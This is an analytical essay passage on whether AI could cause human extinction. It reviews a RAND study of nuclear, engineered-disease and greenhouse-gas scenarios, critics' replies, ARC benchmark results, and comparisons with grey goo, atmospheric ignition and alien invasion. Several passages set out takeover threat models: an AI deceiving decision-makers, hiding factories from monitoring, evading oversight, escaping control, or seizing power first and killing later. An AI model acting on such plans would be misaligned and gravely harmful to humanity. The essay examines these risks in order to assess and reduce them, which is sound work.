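This design can show that extinction is possible, but it can't rule it out. One convincing scenario would disprove the hypothesis, but if all three failed, a method that nobody on the team had thought of might still work. The hypothesis is also harder to disprove because it includes the word "conclusively", so a scenario that the researchers merely couldn't rule out wouldn't be enough.

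### Nuclear weapons

The researchers considered three ways that AI could cause a nuclear attack. A government might give AI a part in the decision to launch. An AI might deceive the people who make that decision, using propaganda about an enemy or false technical data. Or it might break into the systems that control the weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusion that they "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

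Two separate barriers support that verdict. The less durable one is the set of safeguards around launch decisions. The Los Angeles Times reports that the team thought these safeguards would stop AI from causing a nuclear attack "at present", but that this could change if governments build AI into the decision or if an AI gains unauthorised access. Ng wrote in 2023 that no nuclear power had publicly considered letting AI launch weapons on its own.

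Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to arrive on a USB drive. Her example shows that an attacker needs a person's help to reach a system that is cut off from the internet, and that this help is sometimes available.

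The more durable barrier is that the weapons probably couldn't kill everyone even if an AI controlled them all. Vermeer says that the world's 12,000 or so warheads could not irradiate all its usable farmland. An AI that aimed them at the places with the most fuel to burn would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The meteor comparison is weak by itself, since a smaller disaster might still kill everyone. Climate scientists gave a better reason for doubting that nuclear winter would do so, which is that some people live where they could probably still find food.

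This barrier depends on the size of today's arsenals. Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, told The Debrief that extinction would require "more and bigger bombs", but that a country could probably build them if it really wanted to.

### Engineered disease

A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To get the population below 5,000, the threshold for extinction in the 2022 forecasting tournament, a disease would have to kill all but about one person in 1.7 million.

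The RAND team concluded that engineered pathogens probably could kill nearly everyone they infected, and that AI could help the pathogens spread quickly around the world. But communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and people who avoided infection would survive. To kill everyone, an AI would have to find these survivors and reach them by other means.

The AI would have to do this while the people who maintain power stations and data centres were dying along with everyone else. The researchers expected the infrastructure that AI now relies on to shut down as a result. To kill the remaining survivors, the AI would need either human helpers or robots capable of general physical work. The researchers could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out.

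### Heating the planet on purpose

Vermeer doesn't think an AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. His team estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans.

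The heat would reach even a remote island without further effort by an attacker, whereas in the other two scenarios, survivors of the war or plague might be safe there unless the attacker went after them. The researchers therefore wrote that this scenario "does present a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. People could make the gases without AI, so the scenario is better evidence that industry could destroy humanity than that AI would.

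An AI would have to run an enormous chemical industry and hide both its purpose and its effects. A real case suggests how difficult that would be. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that somebody was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of CFC-11, a banned chemical that damages the ozone layer, and researchers later traced much of it to eastern China. If a secret programme made 300 million tonnes of a heat-trapping gas over thirty years, stored it for later release and leaked only 1%, the leaks would average 100,000 tonnes a year, more than seven times the extra CFC-11 emissions. Monitoring stations would detect the leaks only if they measured the right gas, but they already track the main industrial ones.

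The RAND team pointed out that an attacker could also combine methods, using nuclear strikes on the surviving population centres to make up for a less lethal disease. They also thought a small surviving population might die out later, because it would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Both possibilities make extinction more likely than it seems when each scenario is considered alone.

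### Four capabilities and the time to notice them

The researchers concluded that an AI would need all four of the following to cause extinction:

1. The objective of causing it.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough.
4. The ability to keep running without humans to maintain it.

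Vermeer says that an AI that lacks even one of these would fail. He also says that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and that developers have already observed a capacity for scheming and deception in their systems.

Losing control of AI would require less than extinction would. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not cause a loss of control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. RAND's list also includes deception and access to physical systems, but it adds that an AI would have to want extinction and be able to survive without people. Humanity could therefore lose control of AI well before AI could kill everyone.

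None of the extinction scenarios RAND studied would be quick. The AI would need time to get hold of laboratories or factories, and more time after society collapsed to kill the survivors. People could use that time to respond if they noticed the threat. Some of the four capabilities are much easier to monitor than others. An AI could hide its objectives, but it would be hard to hide robots running the power grid or factories making large amounts of chemicals that nobody was buying. Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and fewer nuclear weapons, all of which would help whether or not an AI caused the threat.

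RAND has since rehearsed responses to particular emergencies. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise called Viral Uplift and proposes enhanced biological surveillance, early-warning systems and monitoring of the proliferation of advanced AI. A second report in the series, also called *Infinite Potential*, covers four runs of an exercise in which participants played the president's national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant before they could recommend a response. Moon, with Geist, Meyer and colleagues, has meanwhile looked for warning signs that don't depend on any one scenario. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models that ecologists use for populations and ecosystems.

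### Routes that RAND did not study

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that warns the public about such risks, published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its first complaint was that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three methods humans already know about, when the researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves.

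Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the same point about nuclear weapons. He told Scripps News that he worries about an AI that "does not need to take our nukes", because it could develop its own weapons starting from almost nothing.

This criticism of RAND's method is correct. Failing to find a way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons is not evidence about what it could do with weapons that don't exist yet. But the criticism is much less useful as an answer to Ng, who had asked how extinction would happen. One reader of the Observatory's reply objected that even a rogue AI would have only a limited set of tools and asked for an example of a method that RAND had missed.

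Soares describes a scenario in which AI kills everyone without ever adopting the objective of causing extinction, the first item on RAND's list. Suppose that AI systems escape human control and have some goal that they can better achieve by running more computers. If they don't care about people, he says, they will transform the world in ways that humans can't survive. Vermeer's claim that extinction could not happen by accident applies to the three scenarios his team examined, which don't include this one. Humans have wiped out many species without meaning to, mostly by taking over the land they lived on. But Soares's scenario requires AI-run industry on a planetary scale, so it depends even more than RAND's do on machines that can build and maintain themselves.

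The Observatory's other objection, that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later, seems stronger. Conquerors don't usually kill everyone to rule a country. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. On the Observatory's figures, about 0.01% of the population had to die for the Dutch to lose control of their country. Including the more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who had died in the preceding days raises the share, but it is still well under 0.1%. An AI might likewise win control through a show of force, or through propaganda and hired help. It could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

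This order of events removes most of the obstacles RAND identified. An AI that already governed the world would not need to hide its factories, and it could wait until robots had replaced its human maintainers before it harmed anyone. The analogy with Rotterdam isn't perfect, because people surrender when they expect to live. They would fight much harder if they knew that the victor meant to kill them all, but they might not know.

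Yet the Observatory says extinction would follow "if desired", and it doesn't explain why an AI in control would desire it. RAND deliberately left out motive, so neither fills the gap in Carlsmith's argument between disempowerment and extinction. The Observatory does show that there would be little doubt about whether an AI in control could kill everyone, so the main question would be what it wanted.

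### From a design to a working virus

Other critics think RAND's scenarios already assume too much. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, argued in September 2026 that an AI able to design a lethal virus would not necessarily be able to produce one. He compared making a virus to building a Lego model without instructions. The parts have to go together in the right order and under the right conditions, and one misplaced piece can ruin the result. He also said that drug design would be easy if biology were as predictable as the warnings imply.

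Anselm Levskaya, a Google engineer who has built DNA synthesisers and worked on engineering viruses, agrees. IT之家's *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, quotes him as saying that someone would still have to assemble the virus in a laboratory and test whether it could spread and evade the immune system. Nobody can reliably design those properties on a computer, because they depend on complex biological processes.

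Recent evidence partly supports them. In a study published in *Science* in August 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used an AI model to write hundreds of new genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of them worked, according to Common Dreams' *Scientists Sound Alarm on AI-Generated Biological Viruses Amid Unregulated Industry*. Most of the designs failed, as Xing would expect, and people had to build and test every one. But the 16 successes show that a designer who can make many attempts doesn't need to be right every time. Running such tests on bacteria is far easier than finding out how a disease would spread among people, so the study provides little evidence of how close anyone is to an engineered pandemic.

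Xing also argues that laws and controls on supplies already prevent most attacks. He says instructions for chemical weapons are on the internet, but such weapons are rare. But the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The case shows that determined people can get around the controls, and that a successful attack can still fall far short of a global catastrophe, let alone extinction.

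Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, thinks a superintelligence could get past the laboratory problem by tricking a person into doing the lab work. Scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. Such a trick is plausible for a single experiment, but harder to imagine for a long project in which many specialists would have to overlook what they were making.

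AI's dependence on human upkeep is probably the best reason to doubt that extinction is near. Soares expects that dependence to end once robots can build energy infrastructure, factories and more robots. No such robots exist, and Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his deadlines for selling a humanoid one. Still, an AI that planned well enough to be dangerous would presumably leave its maintainers alone until it no longer needed them, so the dependence delays the danger but doesn't remove it. Vermeer's team evidently takes the progress in robotics seriously. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), which examines the combination of advanced AI and better robots, came only four months after the extinction study.

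Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* draws a more hopeful conclusion from such obstacles. It argues that a superintelligence would have to overcome many physical limits before it could go rogue, and that researchers could intervene at several points. This is a good argument against sudden extinction but a weaker one against a slow loss of control, because people might remove the obstacles themselves by giving AI access to laboratories and factories where it is useful.

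Xing's and Levskaya's objections apply to human attackers too. A terrorist with a virus design would also run into failed experiments and controls on supplies. Anyone who thinks these difficulties rule out extinction by AI-designed disease should worry almost as little about engineered pandemics in general, but most specialists do worry about them.

### AI as a cause of pandemics and nuclear war

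Two of RAND's three scenarios involve the comparison risks. In those cases AI is not a third danger beside pandemics and nuclear war, because it makes one of the other two more likely or more deadly. How much the dangers overlap depends on what the AI does:

| Imagined event | Who intends the deaths | What kills people | Would better defences against pandemics or nuclear war help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
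| Terrorists use AI to design a virus | People | Disease | Yes |
| A faulty AI warning leads a president to launch missiles | Nobody | Nuclear war | Yes |
| A misaligned AI releases a virus | The AI | Disease | Partly, since the AI could plan around them |
| AI-run industry makes the planet uninhabitable | Nobody | Loss of air, food or a bearable climate | No |

RAND's disease scenario may fit the first row better than the third. According to the Los Angeles Times, the researchers imagined humans overseeing and carrying out the attack, with AI helping to design it. Companies already have to guard against this kind of misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with research that could have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more dangerous.

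Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who sits on the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, accepts that AI amplifies the risk of nuclear war but says that the material danger is still the weapons themselves. This amplification may not add much to the risk of extinction. If AI doubled the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 2%, the chance of at least one war in a century would rise from 63% to 87%. If the first war had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, and we ignore any later wars, the chance of extinction would rise from about 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 11,500. Hundreds of millions of people might die in such a war, but the risk of extinction would still be very small.

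Disease is different because AI could increase both the number of people able to attempt an attack and the lethality of the resulting disease. If each factor tripled, the chance of extinction would be about nine times higher, as long as the chances were small to begin with.

The overlap also makes it easy to count the same risk twice. Suppose the chance of extinction from engineered disease would be 1 in 1,000 without AI, and AI raises it to 3 in 1,000. One forecaster might list all 3 under disease, and another might list the extra 2 under AI. Both would be right, but adding the first forecaster's figure for disease to the second's figure for AI would give 5 in 1,000 instead of 3.

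It also affects what governments should do. Better pandemic surveillance would reduce part of the risk from AI, even in a country whose leaders dismissed the idea of rogue AI. It would not help against the AI-run industry in the last row of the table, or against a takeover that didn't involve disease.

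## The comparison with grey goo and alien invasion

Two of RAND's scenarios use nuclear weapons or disease. Critics accept that those are dangerous but dispute the danger from the AI that would use them. Nuclear warheads sit in silos and submarines, and two laboratories still keep live smallpox virus, but no existing AI system could kill everyone. People can imagine one that could, but they can also imagine an invasion by hostile aliens, or grey goo, a swarm of tiny self-copying machines that eat the living world. The critics argue that being imaginable isn't enough to make a disaster a global priority, because the list of such disasters is endless.

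### The case for calling it speculation

The cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat argued along these lines in June 2023, in TechTalks' *Does artificial intelligence threaten human extinction?* Pandemics and nuclear war "actually exist", he wrote, and people understand how they kill. He found it ludicrous to rank a program that predicts the next word alongside them. He thought such programs could pass a bar exam only because their training text contained similar questions. He compared concluding that a program reasons because its answer is well reasoned to concluding that a robot shot Abraham Lincoln because Lincoln is dead.

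Roitblat also objected to stories about future AI, such as one in which a machine built to make paperclips uses up everything humans need to live. He complained that the machine has to be smart enough to outwit humanity but not smart enough to question its goal. Carlsmith's answer to Thorstad also applies here, since a system could understand what people want and still pursue something else. Roitblat's demand for evidence is harder to answer. He accepted that a dangerous AI could be possible, but wanted people to judge its likelihood on "more evidence than just our imagination".

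*Preparing for an AI Apocalypse* (Omaar, 2023) applied the signatories' reasoning to aliens. Many astronomers think intelligent life probably exists elsewhere, because there are billions of galaxies and we know of thousands of planets around other stars. Stephen Hawking warned that advanced aliens might conquer any planet they could reach. Yet no government has stopped exploring space or made planetary defence as high a priority as pandemic preparedness. Omaar thinks politicians should be as calm about AI.

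Andrew Ng also used aliens as a comparison. In June 2023 he had promised to talk to people who feared extinction, and he described those conversations in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. People told him about terrorists with bioweapons, and about AI wiping people out through inattention, as people have done to other species. He found these arguments vague, and wrote that he couldn't prove them wrong, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out.

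All three are right that the burden of proof can't rest entirely on the doubters. But the line between dangers that exist and dangers that don't is less clear than Roitblat suggests, since nobody is known to have engineered a germ that could cause extinction. A real danger can also be very small. Roitblat rightly calls an asteroid strike a real possibility, but Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from asteroids or comets at about one in a million per century. Roitblat also thinks the sun turning into a supernova is less speculative than current AI models causing extinction, but astronomers know that the sun can't do this, because a star needs roughly eight times its mass. It takes good evidence to show that a danger is negligible, and without that evidence we don't know how big the danger is.

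### Chollet on the intelligence explosion

François Chollet, the French engineer who created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, also rejected the 2023 statement. The Algorithmic Bridge's *What You May Have Missed #30* quotes him as writing that "at this time and for the foreseeable future" no AI model or technique could represent an extinction risk. He thought this would remain true even if capabilities kept growing far into the future according to scaling laws, the patterns by which models improve with more data and computing power. His claim is narrower than the alien comparison because it concerns the methods of 2023 and leaves open what a new method might do.

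He had made a broader argument in a late 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Thorstad describes an intelligence explosion as a process in which artificial agents gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, which then grows faster and faster until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who made them. This matters for extinction because it would turn a system slightly better than people into a superintelligence before anyone had time to react.

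A toy model shows what the argument is about. Suppose that making a system one unit better allows it to find *k* further units of improvement, which lead to *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

With *k* at 0.5 the system ends up with 2 units of improvement, and with *k* at 0.9 it ends up with 10. If *k* stays above 1, each round of improvement is bigger than the last until some other resource runs out. A nuclear bomb works in much the same way, with neutrons in place of improvements.

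Chollet's essay can be read as giving reasons why *k* would not stay above 1. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes the essay at length and answers it point by point.

Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. He said a human brain is specialised in the problem of being human and would probably not last long in an octopus's body. He cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. MIRI replied that the theorem covers worlds with no patterns, and our world has many. It gave the example of a coin with an unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2), so four heads in a row give 5/6. A rule that always gives 73% does better if the coin happens to land heads 73% of the time, but the estimates from Laplace's rule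 gradually approach the bias of any coin. Laplace's rule is therefore more general, even though it would be useless if the past were no guide to the future. MIRI thinks humans are more general than octopuses in this sense, and that this is why people have been able to walk on the moon.

Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world, and usually don't solve its biggest problems either. MIRI answered that human brains are all very similar, so we can't learn much from the differences between them about what a very different kind of mind could do. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, for example, but humans, who are also primates, have.

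Chollet's central claim was that intelligence belongs mostly to civilisation. Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as saying that a single human brain "is not capable of designing a greater intelligence than itself", because none of the billions who have lived has done so. He expected civilisation as a whole to build superhuman AI over a long period, but he thought that such an AI, like a single human, would be unable to design a greater intelligence alone. MIRI's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything human players had learned about the game. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play itself millions of times without the waits for chips and experiments that slow AI research. MIRI partly allowed for this when it guessed that researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might make progress only 50 times faster.

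Chollet's last main argument was historical. Science already improves itself, since better instruments and theories help people find even better ones, but he thought its progress had been roughly linear because bottlenecks kept appearing. MIRI broadly agreed about recent science, but blamed bureaucracy and pointed out that the world economy had grown exponentially. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely brings influence, but thought scientific progress had been accelerating.

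The history of computer chips partly supports both sides. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially, doubling about every two years. But in 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Improvement became harder, as Chollet would expect, but adding more researchers sustained it. If AI systems can do the research, adding researchers becomes much easier.

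In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. The gap looks a lot like one of Chollet's bottlenecks.

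He had good reasons to expect bottlenecks, but they don't rule out an explosion. The extinction question also doesn't depend entirely on an explosion. Barak, who liked much of the essay, still saw "a nontrivial chance" of people creating a technology that eventually destroys them, and Carlsmith's argument requires capable systems by 2070, whether they arrive suddenly or gradually.

### The ARC tests

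Chollet thought AI researchers were measuring intelligence badly. A system can do well at a familiar task through practice or memory, so in 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that should be new to whoever attempts them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to another grid. Most people find this fairly easy, but GPT-4o, a leading language model of 2024, scored about 5%.

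In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 76% within the competition's spending limit and 88% with much more computing power. Chollet called this a surprising and important advance, but said he did not think o3 was generally intelligent, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. By July 2026 the original test was almost useless for comparing the best models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's new model scored 97.5%.

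The Foundation had already released a harder version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover both the controls and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all of them. These are the best results that the Foundation reported for AI models:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
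| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% when running in software with memory-management features designed by OpenAI. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the Foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models and says it isn't claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

These results are awkward for Roitblat, who attributed good test scores to memory, because Chollet designed his puzzles to make memory as little help as possible. Roitblat could answer that companies train their models on similar puzzles, and many do, but this is a much weaker claim than saying that a word predictor can only repeat patterns from its training text.

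Chollet's 2023 sentence has held up better than that, at least if read literally. Much of the progress came from training models to reason step by step and letting them compute for longer, so extrapolating the scaling laws of 2023 would not have predicted it. Nor has anyone shown that an existing system could cause extinction. But the "foreseeable future" turned out to be short, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, sixteen months after he wrote. ARC scores also measure only how well a system solves unfamiliar puzzles, so a model could score 100% and still be harmless.

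### How grey goo stopped being frightening

The engineer Eric Drexler described grey goo in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He expected people to build assemblers, machines smaller than a bacterium that would put products together molecule by molecule. The quickest way to get enough assemblers would be to have them build each other. If one could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, there would be about 68 billion after ten hours, and with unlimited ingredients they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Drexler knew that the ingredients would run out long before that. He worried that an accident might be enough to release a replicator tough enough to live in the wild, which might outcompete bacteria and reduce the living world to dust within days.

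The idea reached a wider public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about it in Wired magazine. He said that a machine that copies itself can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He had the same worry about intelligent robots and engineered organisms, and proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous research.

That month the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated limits on how fast grey goo could spread. Pulling living matter apart and rebuilding it as machines takes energy, which ends up as heat. Freitas assumed about 100 million joules per kilogram. The Earth has about 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, so converting all of it would release about 10²³ joules. If this took a week, the heat would average about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, roughly equal to all the sunlight that hits the planet. Freitas calculated that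 replicators would need about 20 months to finish if they worked slowly enough to warm the world by only about 4°C, which he thought was near the limit of immediate detection.

This meant that Drexler's disaster could not happen in a few days without anyone noticing. It did not show that grey goo was impossible, and 20 months is reassuring only if people are watching for it and have a defence ready, and Freitas recommended both.

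Other scientists doubted that anyone could build the machines. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms one by one. Drexler disagreed, and the two debated publicly until 2003. The following year, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed nanotechnology for the government. They found no evidence that anyone would develop such self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and were more concerned about whether tiny particles were poisonous.

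Drexler himself did the most to revise the grey goo scenario. In "Safe exponential manufacturing" (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing didn't need free-living replicators. A desktop-sized factory could use machines that were fixed in place, ran on special ingredients and could not survive outside. Someone could still build grey goo on purpose, but only "with great difficulty and little incentive". They worried more about weapons made with molecular manufacturing.

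Grey goo became less frightening because heat limited how fast it could spread, nobody had a working precursor, and the people who wanted the benefits had a safer way to get them. AI has working precursors and no known equivalent of the heat limit. There might be a safer design. In 2019 Drexler proposed one that closely resembles his factory. Many specialised AI services would do the work that people imagine a single superintelligent agent doing. Carlsmith also took this possibility seriously. But customers are willing to pay for agents that plan and act with little supervision, while nobody would have paid much for grey goo.

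AI looks weaker than grey goo in its ability to replicate, because software is easy to copy but the computers that run it are not. Economics from the Top Down's *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023) argues that without a body that can maintain and reproduce itself, AI poses an existential risk of "precisely zero", because people can always shut it down. RAND's researchers also saw the dependence on human maintainers as an obstacle. But "precisely zero" is too strong, because a virus that terrorists designed with AI would replicate on its own.

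### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists once worried about an extinction scenario that sounded at least as wild as grey goo, and they resolved the worry by calculation. In July 1942 a small group met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would make the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The heat from that fusion would fuse more nitrogen, and the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was extremely unlikely, and the work continued. In August 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case against such a reaction in a Los Alamos report.

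The three physicists compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot gas with the rate at which radiation carries it away. The reaction can sustain itself only if the gain is greater than the loss. Even when they assumed that nitrogen reacts far more readily than they thought likely, the losses were greater at every temperature they considered. The smallest ratio of losses to gains was about 1.6. It would occur only at temperatures far beyond what the bombs of the time could produce, where another physical effect would increase the losses further.

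Even so, the report ended with a call for more work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were poor. Weapons physicists can also be badly wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with a force of 15 megatons. Its designers had expected about 6 because they assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react.

For AI, the closest equivalent to the ratio of gains to losses is *k*, and nobody knows how to calculate it in advance. Even if we knew it, we could predict only how capable AI could become, not whether it would kill anyone. The Algorithmic Bridge points out that the atomic scientists had robust theories to work from. AI has no such theory, as Narayanan and Kapoor also stressed. This is no reason to feel safe, since Bethe could not have concluded in 1942 that the air wouldn't burn if he had been unable to do the calculations.

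### What could be known about aliens

The usual way to estimate the number of alien civilisations, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961, is to multiply the rate at which stars form by the share that have planets, the number of suitable planets each has, the shares of those on which life, intelligence and radio technology appear, and how long such a civilisation lasts. Astronomers have measured the first two factors fairly well, but nobody knows the chance that life begins on a suitable planet, even to within many orders of magnitude. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put the full range of uncertainty about each factor into the calculation, and found a chance of between 53% and 99.6% that we are alone in our galaxy. Omaar's point that there are billions of galaxies therefore doesn't establish that there are alien civilisations near us, let alone that any are on their way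 here.

Some observations could improve the estimate. If a probe found life on Mars that had begun independently of life on Earth, we would have reason to think life much more likely to begin elsewhere. An alien radio signal would show that aliens exist, and a decelerating spacecraft would show that they were coming, but we could not learn much from Earth about what they wanted.

*Homo sapiens* has survived for 200,000 years without an alien invasion, so the limit that Ord and his colleagues calculated for natural extinction risks also applies to aliens who would arrive regardless of what people do. It doesn't apply to Ng's example, in which our radio broadcasts attract the aliens, because those broadcasts are recent. But the speed of light limits where such aliens could have come from. If they had heard a 1936 broadcast and immediately set off at the speed of light, they could have reached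 us by 2026 only from within 45 light-years, a region containing perhaps 1,500 of our galaxy's 100 billion or more stars.

People who worry about AI also use the alien comparison. Fortune (2023) reported that the historian Yuval Noah Harari had called AI an "alien species" that could trigger humanity's extinction, and had said that it differed from atom bombs because it could make decisions. *AI #14*, a newsletter from the same year, quotes the economist Jason Abaluck, who wrote that superhuman AI would be dangerous for the same reason that visiting aliens would be. Stuart Russell imagines an email from a superior alien civilisation announcing that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. He thinks people would panic, yet they take similar forecasts about AI rather calmly.

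These writers do not really contradict Omaar and Ng, because a risk of this kind has two parts: the chance that something much more capable than humans turns up, and the chance that it then kills everyone. Harari and Abaluck use aliens to argue that the second chance is high, while Omaar and Ng use them because the first seems tiny. Barak's essay is relevant to the second part. He thinks treating computer systems as a new species is no more helpful than explaining the weather by gods, and would rather have researchers verify that a system's behaviour stays within set limits. This is sensible advice for engineers, but it doesn't remove the problem, since he also says that people already build technologies they understand too poorly to predict.

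### Comparing the cases feature by feature

| | Grey goo | Igniting the atmosphere | Alien invasion | Extinction from AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do working precursors exist? | Not artificial ones | Yes, from 1945 | None known | Yes, systems that plan and write software |
| Is anyone trying to bring about the thing that might be dangerous? | Hardly anyone | Yes, they wanted the bomb | Hardly anyone | Yes, they want highly capable AI |
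| Does theory limit the danger? | It limits the speed | It all but rules it out | Distance limits the timing | Not much |
| Does the past limit it? | Not for new designs | Not before the first test | Yes, except where people attract attention | No |
| Why would everyone die? | Nothing would be left to eat | The air would burn | Depends on the aliens' motives | Depends on the AI's objectives, or on who uses it |

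On the first two rows, AI looks much more like the atomic bomb in 1942 than like grey goo or aliens. In both cases people were trying hard to build something for other reasons, and extinction was a possible side effect. The main difference, shown in the third row, is that the physicists could calculate whether to worry.

This is the basis of the usual reply to Omaar. AI, unlike an alien fleet, is being built. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* reports four companies' planned investment for one year, much of it in data centres for AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. Companies do miss such targets, and investors have lost large sums on technologies that never worked. But this money is going into systems that already do much of what their makers promised,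 and the ARC scores are one independent check on how fast they improve.

Some critics reply that machines more capable than people are still many decades away. In 2023 Yann LeCun said researchers had no credible blueprint for anything near human-level AI and would find ways to make it safe once they had one. *ASI existential risk*, an essay on superintelligence, answers that the basic concern would remain if such machines eventually arrived, however long that took. That is right, but the length of the wait affects what to do now. If human-level AI were 80 years away, safety researchers might be as badly placed as someone writing aviation rules in 1820. LeCun assumes there will be enough time to make AI safe between having the blueprint and using it, which is easier to believe if progress is slow.

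The critics have a better answer: progress in AI capabilities doesn't show that capable AI would cause extinction. Suppose that in 2017 someone put the chance of highly capable AI this century at 10%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 1%. The combined risk was 1 in 1,000. If progress since then has made the same person certain that such AI is coming, the risk is now 1 in 100. That is ten times higher, and a good reason to stop comparing AI with aliens. But the whole increase comes from the first estimate. The second was a guess in 2017, and spending on data centres or success at ARC puzzles doesn't make it more reliable.

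Capability has some bearing on the second number. An AI that can't plan a week's work couldn't plan human extinction, so systems have to become more capable before they can be dangerous in the way that Carlsmith and RAND describe. But more capable systems might also help people defend themselves, for example by designing vaccines faster. To judge which effect is larger, it would help to know what capable systems do when breaking a rule would bring them closer to a goal. Developers can now observe this directly, whereas nobody has ever had an alien or grey goo to observe.

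## Misbehaviour in tests and the Hugging Face break-in

In 2023 Rose Hadshar of AI Impacts reviewed the literature, collected examples and interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI. Her paper, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, reports strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but no public example of misaligned power-seeking. None of the interviewees were sceptics, yet most thought the evidence for misaligned power-seeking was somewhat speculative. Since then researchers have run many experiments on the question, and in July 2026 AI agents broke into a real company's computers.

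### The evidence in 2023

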